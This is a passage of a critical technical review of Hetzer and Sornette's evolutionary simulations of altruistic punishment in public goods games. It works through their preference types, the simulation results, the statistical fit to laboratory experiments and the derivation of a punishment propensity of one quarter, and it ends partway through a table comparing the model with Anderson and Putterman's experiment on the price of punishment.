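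This design is unusual because a preference that only prompts random changes gives behaviour no direction. A contributor that reacts to a free rider is as likely to punish less in the next period as to punish more, and as likely to raise its contribution as to lower it, even though raising it would usually make matters worse. A simulated free rider that has just lost half its wealth to punishment also changes at random, whereas most punished players in Zurich concluded that they should contribute more.

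If an agent is still dissatisfied after a change, it keeps changing until its condition no longer holds. The preference therefore acts as a stopping rule for a random search. It influences evolution by setting the combinations of traits at which agents stop changing, while selection determines which agents survive long enough to reach them.

Changes to a trait have no upward or downward bias except at zero. Hetzer and Sornette set no upper limit on traits but rule out any change that would make one negative, so an agent with $k = 0$ can only move up. This can raise punishment when preferences are hard to satisfy and agents keep changing their traits. If an agent started at $k = 0$, lived indefinitely and changed its traits every period, its propensity to punish would average about 0.7 after 100,000 changes, without any selection in favour of punishment. A high level of punishment in a run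 can therefore mean that punishers did well, or merely that agents kept changing their traits.

The closest relatives of this mechanism are models of aspiration. Du, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, studied players who have two strategies and compare their payoff $\pi$ with a level $\alpha$ that they aspire to. A player switches to the other strategy with probability

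$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\omega(\alpha - \pi)}}.$$

When $\omega$ is close to zero, players switch more or less at random. When it is very large, they always switch if they earn less than they aspire to and never if they earn more. Hetzer and Sornette's self-regarding agents behave like players with a very large $\omega$ who aspire to last period's profit. Agents averse to disadvantageous inequality aspire to the average profit of the others. The types averse to advantageous inequality have no counterpart among aspiring players, because earning too much never makes an aspiring player dissatisfied.

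The usual alternative to aspiration is imitation, in which players copy someone who did better. Hetzer and Sornette's agents never copy anyone during their lives, but newborns take most of their traits from the wealthiest survivors, so the simulation combines aspiration with imitation. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) cites several other models that combine the two.

The choice between imitation and aspiration can decide which strategy wins. Du and colleagues compared the two when payoffs only slightly influence behaviour. Let $a_h$ be the payoff from strategy A, and $b_h$ the payoff from strategy B, when $h$ of the other three players in a group of four use A. Imitation typically favours A if the four differences $a_h - b_h$ add up to more than zero. Aspiration favours A if the sum is positive when the two middle differences ($h = 1$ and $h = 2$) are each counted three times. In some games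 with more than two players, the two rules favour different strategies. They agree for a simple contest between free riders and contributors who punish at a fixed rate, because each additional punisher in the group improves a punisher's relative payoff by the same amount. This agreement may not carry over to Hetzer and Sornette's model, where agents can have any contribution and any propensity to punish.

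### A group that contributes 10, 10, 10 and 2

Suppose three agents contribute 10 units each, a fourth contributes 2, and the three contributors have the same propensity to punish, $k$. The project pays everyone 12.8 units, so before punishment each contributor has a profit of 2.8 and the free rider has 10.8. Each contributor then spends $8k$ units on punishment, and the free rider loses $3 \times 3 \times 8k = 72k$. Their profits are equal when $k$ is 1/8, the same value at which free riding stops being profitable in Hetzer and Sornette's equations.

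With $k = 0$, $k = 1/8$ and $k = 1/4$, the following agents meet their preference conditions.

| | $k=0$ | $k=1/8$ | $k=1/4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of each contributor | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Profit of the free rider | 10.8 | 1.8 | −7.2 |
| Inequality aversion | Everyone | Nobody | Everyone |
| Disadvantageous inequality aversion | Contributors | Nobody | Free rider |
| Advantageous inequality aversion | Free rider | Nobody | Contributors |
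| Inequity aversion | Everyone | Everyone | Nobody |
| Disadvantageous inequity aversion | Contributors | Contributors | Nobody |
| Advantageous inequity aversion | Free rider | Free rider | Nobody |

At $k = 1/8$ all profits are equal, so inequality-averse agents do not object. Inequity-averse agents do, because the contributors put in five times as much as the free rider but earned no more. At $k = 1/4$ the free rider earns 8 units less than the contributors, which inequality-averse agents object to and inequity-averse agents accept.

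Self-regarding agents are content at all three levels if their profit is the same as in the previous period. They object only to moving up a level, since each increase in $k$ lowers everyone's profit.

At $k = 1/4$ the free rider still changes its traits under all six other-regarding preferences, because a profit of −7.2 is below the minimum consumption. But the contributors keep their traits under all three forms of inequity aversion. Under symmetric or advantageous inequality aversion, they continue to change their traits at random and may drift away from a level of punishment that works well for them.

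The same group shows how selection works if each agent starts with 10 units of wealth. This example ignores changes in traits, which are negligible over a few periods. With $k = 0$ the average profit is 4.8, and every agent consumes that amount. Each contributor therefore loses 2 units of wealth per period, while the free rider gains 6. In the sixth period the wealth of all three contributors falls below zero and they die. Only the free rider survives, so the three newborns contribute about 2 units each.

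With $k = 1/8$, everyone earns and consumes 1.8 units, and nobody's wealth changes. With $k = 1/4$, the average profit is negative, so the agents consume only the minimum. The contributors save almost 0.8 units per period, while the free rider loses 7.2 and dies in the second period. Its replacement contributes about 10 units and has a $k$ of about 1/4. From then on there is hardly anyone to punish, and each member earns a profit of about 6.

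The contributors do well here partly because all three punish equally. A second-order free rider among them, who contributed but did not punish, would save 2 units, and its wealth would count for more when the newborn inherits.

### When everyone is equal

In the text of the first 2013 paper, Hetzer and Sornette describe disadvantageous inequity aversion more loosely than in their formula. According to the text, an agent objects if it has contributed at least as much as the others and earned no more than they did. Four agents who each contribute 10 units and earn 6 would all meet this condition and keep changing their traits, even though none of them is at a disadvantage. The formula excludes such cases by requiring one of the two comparisons to be strict. In the second 2013 paper, Hetzer and Sornette use the stricter version in the text as well, while the 2009 preprint has only the looser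 wording.

This matters mainly at the start of a run. Contributions change by random fractions of a unit, so exact ties are very unlikely once the agents have begun to differ. But at the start everyone contributes nothing and earns nothing, so under the stricter wording nobody has a reason to object to the distribution of profits. The 2013 simulation gets going because of the minimum consumption of 0.0001 units. A profit of zero is below it, so all agents with other-regarding preferences change their traits. Everyone's wealth also falls below zero in the first period, and replacement brings in small random differences even among self-regarding agents.

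The 2009 preprint had no such minimum. Its agents changed their contributions only when profit was lower than consumption, and both started at zero. No agent's wealth would have fallen below zero either. As written, these rules would keep contributions at zero forever, so the program presumably had some other source of variation.

### From the 2009 version to the 2013 version

Hetzer and Sornette changed a good deal between the preprint and the first 2013 paper.

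| | 2009 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Types of preference | Five | Seven, including advantageous inequality and inequity aversion |
| Self-regarding agents change when | Profit is below consumption | Profit is below that of the previous period |
| Traits that the preference affects | Punishment only | Punishment and contribution |
| Contributions change when | Profit is below consumption, for every type | The preference condition holds, or profit is below the minimum (except for self-regarding agents) |
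| Consumption | Last recorded rise in the group's average wealth, or zero if it fell | The group's average profit, or 0.0001 if that is larger |
| Newborn's traits | Plain average of the survivors, with two noisier variants | Average weighted by wealth, plus a small random number |
| Competition between preferences | No | Yes, two at a time |
| Length of runs | 1 million periods | 10 million periods |

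In the 2009 version, a contributor who disliked earning less than a free rider changed how much it punished, but it kept contributing the same amount as long as its profit covered its consumption. In the 2013 version, the same dissatisfaction makes it change both its punishment and its contribution, so a preference can also help determine whether contributions are stable.

The two definitions of a self-regarding agent also lead to different behaviour. An agent that earns a steady but inadequate profit would keep changing its propensity to punish under the 2009 rule but keep it fixed under the 2013 rule. An agent whose high profit falls slightly would do the opposite. Neither definition describes the selfish player of economic theory, who would stop punishing because it costs money.

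Selection is much weaker in the 2009 model. In Hetzer and Sornette's original formula, the group consumes in each period what it saved, on average, two periods earlier. If the average profit is steady, consumption averages half that profit over time. An agent can therefore earn somewhat less than the rest of its group and still build up wealth, whereas in the 2013 model any agent that stays below the average eventually dies. A newborn in the 2009 model also takes as much from a poor survivor as from a rich one, so an agent's success affects the next generation only by keeping that agent alive.

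Agents with disadvantageous inequity aversion lived for about 17,000 periods on average in the 2009 version, while agents in the 2013 version lived for about 160. Hetzer and Sornette say a 2009 run lasted several hundred generations, but a million periods is only about 60 average lifetimes. A run of 10 million periods in the 2013 version is more than 60,000 lifetimes.

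## How much punishment evolves under each preference type

In the runs with a single type of preference, Hetzer and Sornette tracked the median propensity to punish, $k$, across 800 groups (3,200 agents) for 10 million periods. They compared it with the median in the three laboratory experiments, 0.25, or one unit spent for every four units of shortfall.

| Preference | What happens to the median $k$ |
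|---|---|
| Self-regarding | Stays well below the laboratory level |
| Inequality aversion, wide tolerance | Stays low |
| Inequality aversion, narrow tolerance | Keeps rising |
| Disadvantageous or advantageous inequality aversion | Goes far above the laboratory level and does not settle |
| Inequity aversion, symmetric or advantageous | Goes far above the laboratory level and does not settle |
| Disadvantageous inequity aversion | Settles near 0.25 |

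Hetzer and Sornette's first result is that some punishment evolved under all six other-regarding preferences. This is weak evidence that punishing benefited agents, because under most of these preferences agents' traits never stopped changing, which by itself makes $k$ drift upward. Under one preference, the traits settled with $k$ at the level observed in the laboratory, which is more informative.

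For symmetric inequality aversion, the outcome depends on how large a difference in profit agents tolerate. Hetzer and Sornette tried tolerances of 0, 0.000625, 0.00125 and 0.0025 units, and none reproduced the data. Punishment goes from too weak to too strong as the tolerance narrows, so some value in between might give a median near 0.25, at least for a while. But someone would have to choose that value to fit the data, whereas disadvantageous inequity aversion has no tolerance to adjust.

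The 2009 preprint covered five of the types in runs of one million periods, and their punishment levels ranked in much the same order as in 2013. Self-regarding agents punished little, and Hetzer and Sornette found that even this disappeared when agents did not have to consume anything. Disadvantageous inequity aversion fitted the data, while symmetric inequity aversion and disadvantageous inequality aversion produced far too much punishment. However, the preprint describes all four other-regarding types as reaching a stable distribution of $k$, while in 2013 only disadvantageous inequity aversion did. The later runs were ten times longer and used different rules for change and replacement, either of which could be the reason.

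### How disadvantageous inequity aversion settles

Hetzer and Sornette followed eight groups of disadvantageous inequity averse agents for 5 million periods. Agents were wealthiest when their $k$ was near 0 or near 0.25. Many agents with a $k$ between 0.125 and 0.2 died.

When $k$ is below 0.125, punishment is too light to cancel a free rider's advantage. Some contributor is therefore usually dissatisfied and keeps changing its traits at random, so its $k$ drifts up from zero. An agent that lived indefinitely and changed every period would first reach 0.125 after about 1,900 changes on average, a tiny fraction of a run of 10 million periods.

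Between 0.125 and 0.2, agents' profits keep rising above and falling below what they have to consume. Hetzer and Sornette call this range unstable but do not derive its limits from the game. A calculation suggests where the instability comes from. Suppose all four agents have the same $k$, and some contribute $d$ units less than the others.

| Low contributors in the group | High contributor's profit minus a low contributor's | High contributors earn more when |
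|---|---|---|
| 1 | $d(8k-1)$ | $k > 1/8$ |
| 2 | $d(4k-1)$ | $k > 1/4$ |
| 3 | $-d$ | Never |

When $k$ is between 1/8 and 1/4, a single low contributor earns less than the others, but two low contributors earn more than the other two members. One birth or a few small changes in contributions can therefore reverse which type earns more. High and low contributors both sometimes run out of wealth, which fits the many deaths in this range.

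Above 0.2, agents' profits steadily cover their consumption. Each member of a group consumes the group's average profit, so everyone's profits can cover their consumption only if all members earn about the same, which in practice means contributing about the same. Agents then have little to object to and mostly keep their traits. Those with a $k$ near 0.25 also build up more wealth than those with a much lower $k$, so newborns take after them.

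This explains why agents leave the low values of $k$ but not why they stop at 0.25. According to Hetzer and Sornette, agents can both satisfy their preference and cover their consumption only near that value. But if four agents contribute the same amount, there is nobody to punish and they all earn the same, whether $k$ is 0.25 or 0.5. Agents may stop near 0.25 simply because it is the first calm region they reach as they rise from zero. All the single-type runs started at zero, so they cannot show whether a population that started at 0.5 would come down.

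### Why the other types do not settle

Self-regarding agents are wealthiest when $k$ is near zero, so selection favors less punishment. They also repeatedly earn less than in the previous period, and each time this happens they change their traits again. Hetzer and Sornette conclude that the agents' $k$ stays between 0 and 0.2 without settling.

That does not explain why selection favours a $k$ of zero in this population and 0.25 in the other. An agent's profit depends on contributions and punishment, not on its preference, so two agents with the same traits in the same kind of group face the same selection. The difference must come from when agents change. A self-regarding contributor whose profit is steadily below a free rider's has no reason to change, because it earns as much as in the previous period. A disadvantageous inequity averse contributor in the same position changes every period,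 so it has many more chances to drift across the unstable range.

Populations with symmetric or advantageous inequity aversion quickly pass 0.125. Hetzer and Sornette report that these agents never become permanently content above that level, and that no single value of $k$ above 0.2 makes them wealthiest. Neither observation explains why these populations fail to settle.

In a group where one agent contributes 10 units and three contribute 2 each, the high contributor earns 8 units less than each of the others at every $k$. Advantageous inequity aversion therefore leaves the three low contributors dissatisfied however heavy the punishment is, while disadvantageous inequity aversion leaves the high contributor dissatisfied. Neither preference can guarantee that everyone is content, but they differ in which agents stay dissatisfied and keep changing.

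This may matter because the lowest contributors in a group punish nobody, so their own $k$ does not reduce their wealth. In this example they are also the ones getting richer, so newborns inherit mostly from them, and a high $k$ can spread without its carriers losing anything by punishing. A high contributor loses wealth through its $k$ whenever someone contributes less. This could explain why punishment rises so much under symmetric and advantageous inequity aversion, but Hetzer and Sornette did not test this explanation.

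Hetzer and Sornette argue that selection works against all three kinds of inequality aversion. Agents with symmetric inequality aversion become content only when $k$ is below 0.2, since heavier punishment creates a new inequality, but agents with a $k$ well above 0.2 are the wealthiest. The population therefore never reaches a state in which agents are both content and successful.

The argument fits the symmetric type best. It explains less about disadvantageous inequality aversion, which is almost the same rule as disadvantageous inequity aversion. Apart from ties, the two differ only when an agent contributes less and earns less than the average of the others. An inequality-averse agent then changes its traits, while an inequity-averse agent keeps them unless its profit is below the minimum consumption. Hetzer and Sornette do not trace the steps by which this one difference makes punishment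 settle at 0.25 under inequity aversion but rise far above that under inequality aversion.

### Contributions and spending when punishment is fixed

In another set of runs, Hetzer and Sornette held $k$ constant at values from 0 to 1 and let only contributions evolve. All agents were averse to disadvantageous inequity and started with contributions of about 10 units. After 20,000 periods, average contributions across 1,000 groups had collapsed where $k$ was below about 0.125. They rose steeply with $k$ between that point and 0.25, then stayed at their highest level.

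These two values are the thresholds calculated above for one and two low contributors. Because the groups started with contributions of about 10, these runs show that punishment can preserve existing cooperation but don't show whether it can create it.

Hetzer and Sornette also measured spending on punishment over 5 million periods in 3,200 groups. Above 0.125, a higher $k$ led to less spending, because the threat of heavier punishment kept contributions closer together and left less to punish. Among the values that sustained full contributions, spending was lowest at about 0.25. (With $k$ at zero nobody spends anything, but nobody contributes either.)

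They suggest that agents may have "selected" 0.25 because it sustains cooperation with the least waste. But groups in their model do not compete, so wasting less on punishment does not give a group more descendants. The low waste at 0.25 results from where the thresholds lie, and does not by itself explain why agents end up there.

The 2009 version gave similar results, but with a higher threshold. Hetzer and Sornette started 800 groups at contributions of about 50 units, and cooperation survived only when $k$ was near 0.2 or above. The payoffs per unit are the same in both versions, so the higher threshold must come from the rules for changing traits and replacing agents, or from the different starting point.

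The preprint also tested a habit that Hetzer and Sornette found in the Zurich data. Players whose last change in contribution had been followed by a higher return tended to change their contribution in the same direction again. When the simulated agents had this habit and could not punish, contributions that started at about 50 decayed within a few thousand periods. With $k$ fixed at 0.2, contributions remained stable. Adding the habit to the runs in which $k$ evolved did not change the resulting distribution of punishment.

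### When two preferences compete

A preference that matches the data when every agent has it might still disappear when it competes with other preferences. Hetzer and Sornette therefore tested disadvantageous inequity aversion against each of the other six types in turn. Each contest started with 512 agents in 128 groups, all with the rival preference. Disadvantageous inequity aversion took over the population in all six contests.

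The new preference enters through a small random error in inheritance. In a group where everybody has the rival preference, about one newborn in 800 gets disadvantageous inequity aversion instead. If agents live for about 160 periods on average, a group of four has a birth roughly every 40 periods and gets its first such newborn after about 32,000 periods. Over 10 million periods, this would give the preference about 300 chances to spread through each group. Since agents never move between groups, it has to arise and spread in each one separately.

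A rival preference can reappear through the same kind of error, so a takeover lasts only if the returning preference fails to spread. Rivals reappear less often when members of the population live longer, because fewer deaths mean fewer births in which the error can occur.

According to Hetzer and Sornette, the takeovers happen because agents with disadvantageous inequity aversion have more wealth on average, change their traits less erratically and live longer. In groups that also contained self-regarding agents, they tended to earn more than they consumed, while the self-regarding agents tended to earn less. Hetzer and Sornette attribute this to the self-regarding agents' unsteady behaviour, which costs them money through unequal contributions and punishment. They report essentially the same pattern for the other five contests.

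These reasons overlap. Agents who live longer have more time to accumulate wealth, as Hetzer and Sornette acknowledge, and they live longer partly because they stop changing once their traits work well. Disadvantageous inequity aversion may therefore win mainly because it lets agents keep traits that work well. To find out how much the sense of fairness matters, one could add a type that, unlike the existing seven, stops changing for some other reason, such as having earned enough for several periods in a row.

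Hetzer and Sornette report only contests that involve disadvantageous inequity aversion, and none with more than two preference types. We therefore do not know whether, say, symmetric inequity aversion would also displace self-regarding agents, or whether a mixture of several preferences could last.

### Comparing the simulation with the laboratory

To compare agents with people, Hetzer and Sornette turned the agents' punishment rule around. For pairs of players in which $i$ contributed more than $j$ and spent $p_{ij}$ units on punishing $j$, they calculated

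$$k_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij}}{m_i - m_j}.$$

In 2013, Hetzer and Sornette compared these values with the simulated ones using a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the values from both samples together and checks whether those from one sample tend to rank higher. The test rejected the hypothesis that the two samples came from the same distribution for every preference type except disadvantageous inequity aversion, where the p-value was 0.943. That p-value means that if the samples did come from the same distribution, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 94% of the time. It does not mean that the model has a 94% chance of being right.

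Failing to find a difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one that mattered. Here the data do narrow down the median. Hetzer and Sornette's *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment in Public Good Games* gives 95% confidence intervals of 0.242 to 0.266 for the 2000 experiment, 0.249 to 0.334 for the 2002 experiment and 0.157 to 0.261 for the Boston one. All three contain 0.25, and a simulated median of 0.5 would have fallen well outside them.

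For the pooled data, the interval runs from 0.25 to 0.25. Its zero width is probably due to players contributing and punishing in whole units, rather than to extraordinary precision. Spending 1 unit on a gap of 4, 2 on a gap of 8 or 5 on a gap of 20 all give exactly 0.25. When many values are identical, the median can stay the same in almost every resampling of the data.

The intervals may also be too narrow. The same students appear in many pairs over several rounds, and a student who punishes heavily in one round may well do so in the next. Treating these observations as independent overstates how much information they contain. A similar problem affects the evidence that people's tendency to punish stays constant during an experiment. Hetzer and Sornette compared the first round with the full data set and found no significant difference (p = 0.31), but the full data set includes the first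 round.

The Mann-Whitney test is also largely insensitive to how much people differ from one another. If every agent had a $k$ of 0.25, while half of the people had 0.05 and the other half 0.45, the test would find no difference. For the 2009 comparison, Hetzer and Sornette used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and can therefore detect differences in spread as well as in the middle. For disadvantageous inequity aversion, the p-value was about 0.2, so samples from a single distribution would differ at least this much about one time in five. The other four types had p-values of practically zero.

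The preprint's result is thus compatible with the whole laboratory distribution, but the match is not as close as the 0.943 for the median might suggest. Hetzer and Sornette also matched different values in the two versions, a most common value of about 0.2 in 2009 and a median of 0.25 in 2013. Both figures can be right, because a skewed distribution can peak below its median. But the model, the data and the way of summarising them had all changed by 2013, so the second match does not simply repeat the first.

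Hetzer and Sornette say the fit requires no adjustable parameters. They took the group size, the return factor and the effectiveness of punishment from the experiments and did not tune $k$. But they picked the best-fitting preference out of seven, so one good match is less surprising than it would be if they had predicted it beforehand.

### Pairs without punishment, and pooled treatments

The meaning of the laboratory figure of 0.25 depends on whether it includes pairs in which the higher contributor did not punish. Hetzer and Sornette write that they sampled "all realized" punishments. This could mean every pair with unequal contributions, counting those without punishment as zero, or only the pairs in which someone punished.

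The amounts of punishment in the experiments support the narrower meaning. In Boston and among strangers in the 2000 experiment, the three other players together imposed only about 1 to 2.4 units of punishment for a shortfall of ten units, so each spent on average less than 0.1 units per unit of shortfall. With an average that low, the median could hardly be 0.25 if it included the zeros.

Simulated agents always punish everyone who contributed less than they did. With a $k$ of 0.25, three contributors together spend 7.5 units punishing a player who contributed ten units less than each of them. That is about three times what strangers spent in the 2000 experiment, and more than three times what players spent in Boston. The model therefore seems to match how hard people punish when they choose to, but it greatly overstates how much punishment a free rider receives. A model in which agents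 sometimes don't punish a free rider would need another trait, the probability of punishing at all.

The preprint has a different problem with pairs. Hetzer and Sornette averaged twelve values of $k$ for each group, but four players form only six pairs, and the formula applies only to the higher contributor in each. The other six values would be zero, or negative if a low contributor punished a high one. If Hetzer and Sornette included these six values, the values lowered each group's average, perhaps by half.

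The 2013 papers also pooled all the treatments, while the preprint used only strangers and left out the final round. Including partners mixes strategic punishment into a figure meant to represent altruistic punishment. The effect on the median is probably small, because only 40 of the 440 players were partners, and the intervals for the 2002 and Boston experiments, which had only strangers, also contain 0.25.

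Hetzer and Sornette's reason for pooling the Boston treatments is harder to defend. They state that hiding punishment did not significantly change how much people punished, which contradicts Fudenberg and Pathak's findings. The hidden treatment is also the cleanest test of altruistic punishment, so its own median would have been a better target for the model than the pooled median.

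## The predicted level of punishment and tests that vary its cost

In the simulation, the median propensity to punish settled near 0.25 after millions of random changes. In their second 2013 paper, Hetzer and Sornette derive the same figure with a few lines of algebra. The algebra also gives values for other group sizes and costs of punishment, which experiments can test.

The agents in this derivation are more calculating than the simulated ones. They share one propensity to punish, $k$, and each chooses the contribution that maximises its relative profit, here the sum of the differences between its own profit and each other member's. They do not know what the others will contribute, but they have expectations about it. As before, each member punishes everyone who contributed less than it did, spending $k$ units per unit of shortfall.

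### When free riding stops paying

Suppose that all four members contribute 10 units and one of them drops to 9. The project still pays everyone the same amount, so this member moves one unit ahead of each of the others. The other three then spend $k$ units each on punishment, which costs the low contributor $3 \times 3 \times k = 9k$. Since the punishers are each $k$ poorer as well, the low contributor falls back by $8k$ relative to each of them. Contributing less therefore raises relative profit only if $k$ is below 1/8. For a group of $n$ members and an effectiveness of $r$, the threshold is

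$$k^{+} = \frac{1}{(n-1)\,r - 1}.$$

Below the threshold, a member who contributes slightly less than the others earns more than they do, so contributions fall until members can barely cover their minimum consumption. If everyone contributes $m$, each member earns $(g-1)m$, so the lowest sustainable contribution is $c_{\text{fix}}/(g-1)$. With the minimum consumption used in the simulation, this is less than 0.0002 units. Hetzer and Sornette call this regime "defection".

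Above the threshold, contributing less than the others lowers a member's relative profit. Contributing more also lowers it, because everyone shares the proceeds of the extra unit but only one member pays for it. Any common contribution is therefore stable, whether it is 5 units or 20, and the level a group reaches depends on what its members expected of each other at the start. Hetzer and Sornette place the laboratory groups in this coordination regime because contributions did not collapse and became more alike over time. But the model does not explain why the partners in Zurich ended up near 18 units and the strangers near 12.

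### Where one quarter comes from

So far, everyone else contributed the same amount. In general, an agent expects some members to contribute more than it does and others less. Let $a$ be the share of the others that it expects to contribute more. If the agent raises its contribution by one unit, its own expected profit changes by

$$-1 + \frac{g}{n} + (n-1)\,k\,\bigl[r a - (1-a)\bigr].$$

It pays one unit and gets $g/n$ back. Members who contribute more punish it less, which saves it $r k$ for each of them, but it spends another $k$ on punishing each member who contributes less. Meanwhile, the expected profit of another member changes by

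$$\frac{g}{n} + k a - r k (1-a),$$

because those above the agent save on punishing it and those below receive more punishment from it. At the best contribution, the two changes are equal, and subtracting one from the other gives

$$-1 + k a\,\bigl[(n-1)r - 1\bigr] - k(1-a)\,\bigl[(n-1) - r\bigr] = 0.$$

This is equation 15 of the paper, set to zero and divided by $n-1$. The return factor $g$ has dropped out, since everyone gets the same share of the project. With four players and an effectiveness of 3, the last bracket is zero as well, which leaves $8ka = 1$. In the general case, solving for $k$ gives equation 18:

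$$k = \frac{1}{1 - n + r + a\,(n-2)(r+1)}.$$

An agent that expects everyone else to contribute more has $a = 1$, and the formula returns the threshold of 1/8. An agent that expects half of the others to contribute more has $a = 1/2$, which gives

$$k^{*} = \frac{2}{n\,(r-1)} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

Hetzer and Sornette call this the optimal propensity to punish, but the agent in the calculation takes $k$ as given and chooses how much to contribute. Reading the equation this way shows why one quarter is special.

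| Propensity to punish in the group | Share of the others an agent wants above it | Effect on contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 or less | All | They collapse |
| 1/6 | Three quarters | They drift down |
| 1/4 | Half | They stay where they are |
| 1/2 | One quarter | They drift up |

When $k$ is 1/2, every agent wants to contribute more than three quarters of the other agents. They cannot all succeed, so contributions rise. When $k$ is 1/6, they all want to be in the lower part of the group, so contributions fall. Everyone aims for the middle only when $k$ is 1/4, where contributing one unit too little reduces an agent's relative profit by the same amount as contributing one unit too much.

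That makes one quarter a balance point for contributions, but Hetzer and Sornette still need to explain why evolution should bring $k$ there. Their explanation is disadvantageous inequity aversion. Agents with this preference are content only if those who contribute more also earn more, which requires $k$ to be greater than the value in equation 18. After assuming that agents contribute the median amount, they set $a$ to 1/2 and take the resulting lower limit as the prediction. But a lower limit does not explain why $k$ should stay close to it, since a group with a $k$ of 1/2 would also satisfy the preference.

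The preference only moves the population out of the defection regime, and the predicted value of one quarter comes from the assumption about the median. Any other preference that raised $k$ above 1/8 would lead to the same value. Even a perfect match with laboratory results would therefore be weak evidence for disadvantageous inequity aversion in particular.

### Relative profit and own profit

Everything above assumes that agents care about how their profit compares with other people's. Someone who cares only about their own profit does a different sum. Contributing one unit less saves this person 0.6 units, because they also lose 0.4 units of their own return from the project. If everyone else contributes more, the punishment costs them $9k$, so free riding stops paying at $k = 0.6/9 = 1/15$. If half of the others contribute more, the balance point is

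$$k = \frac{2\,(1 - g/n)}{(n-1)(r-1)} = \frac{1}{5}.$$

| What the agent maximises | Everyone else contributes more | Half of the others contribute more |
|---|---|---|
| Relative profit | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Own profit | 1/15 | 1/5 |

The exact match at one quarter thus depends on choosing relative profit. Equation 17 in the paper, as printed, is the condition for maximising own profit, although the equations before and after it are for relative profit. Solving it would give 1/5. The slip does not affect the result, because equation 15 leads directly to equation 18. The paper also contains the value 1/15, as the lowest propensity to punish that Hetzer and Sornette assign to self-regarding agents.

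Darcet and Sornette had already published a result of 0.2 from the calculation for own profit. They suggested that evolution has tuned punishment so that the average person expects neither to gain nor to lose by contributing one more unit. People need not do the calculation themselves, because selection would have given them the same habits as if they had. Darcet and Sornette did not need to know how much people contribute. They assumed $a = 1/2$ because, whatever the distribution of contributions, on average half of the others contribute less than a person picked at random.

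Darcet and Sornette compared their result with Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment. If three players punish with a $k$ of 0.2, together they spend 0.6 units per unit of shortfall. Darcet and Sornette called the agreement between this figure and the average spending of groups "striking", and stressed that they had not adjusted any parameters. The later paper makes the same point about 0.25, using data that include the same experiment.

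One comparison used a group's average spending and the other used the median across pairs, so 0.2 and 0.25 can both appear to fit the data. The medians fit 0.25 better. The 95% intervals exclude 0.2 for both of Fehr and Gächter's experiments but include it for the Boston experiment, and these intervals are probably too narrow. Neither number was a forecast, and the data had been public for years when Hetzer and Sornette derived 0.25.

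Darcet and Sornette also applied their method to two other games. In one, an allocator decides how much of 100 units to give to a recipient, and an onlooker can pay to punish the allocator at an effectiveness of 3. Giving one more unit costs the allocator one unit but narrows the gap between allocator and recipient by two, which saves the allocator $2 \times 3k$ in punishment. A $k$ of 1/6 is therefore just enough to make giving worthwhile, up to an equal split. Darcet and Sornette propose that this value evolved because it gives the cheapest punishment that works, and it fits the data on onlookers fairly well. In the other game, the ultimatum game, the predicted rejection rates fitted French participants but not Indian ones. Darcet and Sornette attributed the mismatch to the Indian participants' falling offers, which suggested that behaviour had not yet settled.

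However, the rule for picking $k$ differs between these games. If evolution favours the cheapest punishment that deters a lone free rider, $k$ should be 1/15 in the public goods game studied here. The figure of 1/5 comes instead from averaging over people's positions in the group. Applying the cheapest-punishment rule to all the games would have predicted only a third as much punishment in this one.

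Darcet and Sornette's simulation offers some independent support. Its agents began with propensities spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average had to fall from 0.5. After 500 rounds with an effectiveness of 3.5, the most common values were close to the 0.16 that their formula gives. Hetzer and Sornette's runs with one preference type all began at zero, so they could not show such a fall. But the earlier model had different rules, including a consumption of about 3 units per round and new agents drawn from around the population average, so it does not show what the later model would do from a high starting point.

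### How exact the match is

The median that Hetzer and Sornette calculate from their 440 subjects is exactly 0.25, with a standard error of 0.0013. Subjects chose whole units, which probably explains the median's zero-width confidence interval and also makes an exact match more likely. Among pairs whose contributions differ by ten units or less, the closest possible ratios to 1/4, other than 1/4 itself, are 2/9 and 2/7, or about 0.22 and 0.29. If typical punishment is anywhere in that range, the median is likely to be exactly 0.25. The data therefore agree with the formula to within a few hundredths, but they can't test it more precisely than that.

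Small gaps also distort the figure, because players can spend only whole units. A player who punishes someone for contributing two units less must spend at least one unit, a ratio of 1/2. For a gap of one unit, the smallest possible ratio is 1. If the sample contains only pairs in which someone punished, as the low average punishment in these experiments suggests, these minimums raise the median, because a player who would have liked to spend 0.4 units either spends one or is left out of the sample.

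The match is also sensitive to the assumed effectiveness, since the formula gives 1/3 at an effectiveness of 2.5 and 1/6 at 4. Effectiveness was only approximately 3 in Fehr and Gächter's first experiment, so that experiment can't support an exact match.

### What happens when the price changes

Experiments that vary the effectiveness of punishment test the formula more strictly, because a single value near one quarter could have many explanations. For groups of four, the formula gives the following values.

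| Effectiveness $r$ | Threshold $k^{+}$ | Balance point $k^{*}$ | Loss each punisher imposes per unit of shortfall ($rk^{*}$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | None | – |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1/11 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The model predicts that people spend more on punishment when it is less effective. This is not a very demanding prediction, since drivers may also spend more on petrol when its price rises, even though they buy less of it. The last column gives a more distinctive prediction, that as punishment gets more expensive, people increase their spending so much that the free rider loses more than before. If punishment is like other things people buy, the free rider should lose less. The version with own profit also predicts a larger loss, since it too depends on effectiveness only through $1/(r-1)$.

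Anderson and Putterman (2003), in *Do Non-strategic Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand?*, tested whether people buy less punishment when it costs more. They had 216 students play five rounds in groups of three, and no two students were in the same group twice. Each player received ten experimental dollars per round, and every dollar contributed paid 60 cents to each member. After contributing, each player privately learned what it would cost to reduce another player's earnings by a dollar. This price varied at random from round to round, from 0 to 120 cents in one treatment, 0 to 30 in another, and 30 to 70 in the third. Because players had already contributed, the price could not affect how much free riding there was to punish in that round.

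The table compares average purchases at four prices with the formula's predictions for groups of three. The observed figures are averages over all other members, including those who contributed a lot, so they are on a different scale from the predictions and only the trends are comparable.

| Price of taking one dollar | Equivalent effectiveness | Dollars taken from each other member | Dollars spent on this | Formula: loss per unit of shortfall |
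|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 20 | 1.95 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 10 cents | 10 | 1.62 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| 60 cents | 1.7 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 1.67 |
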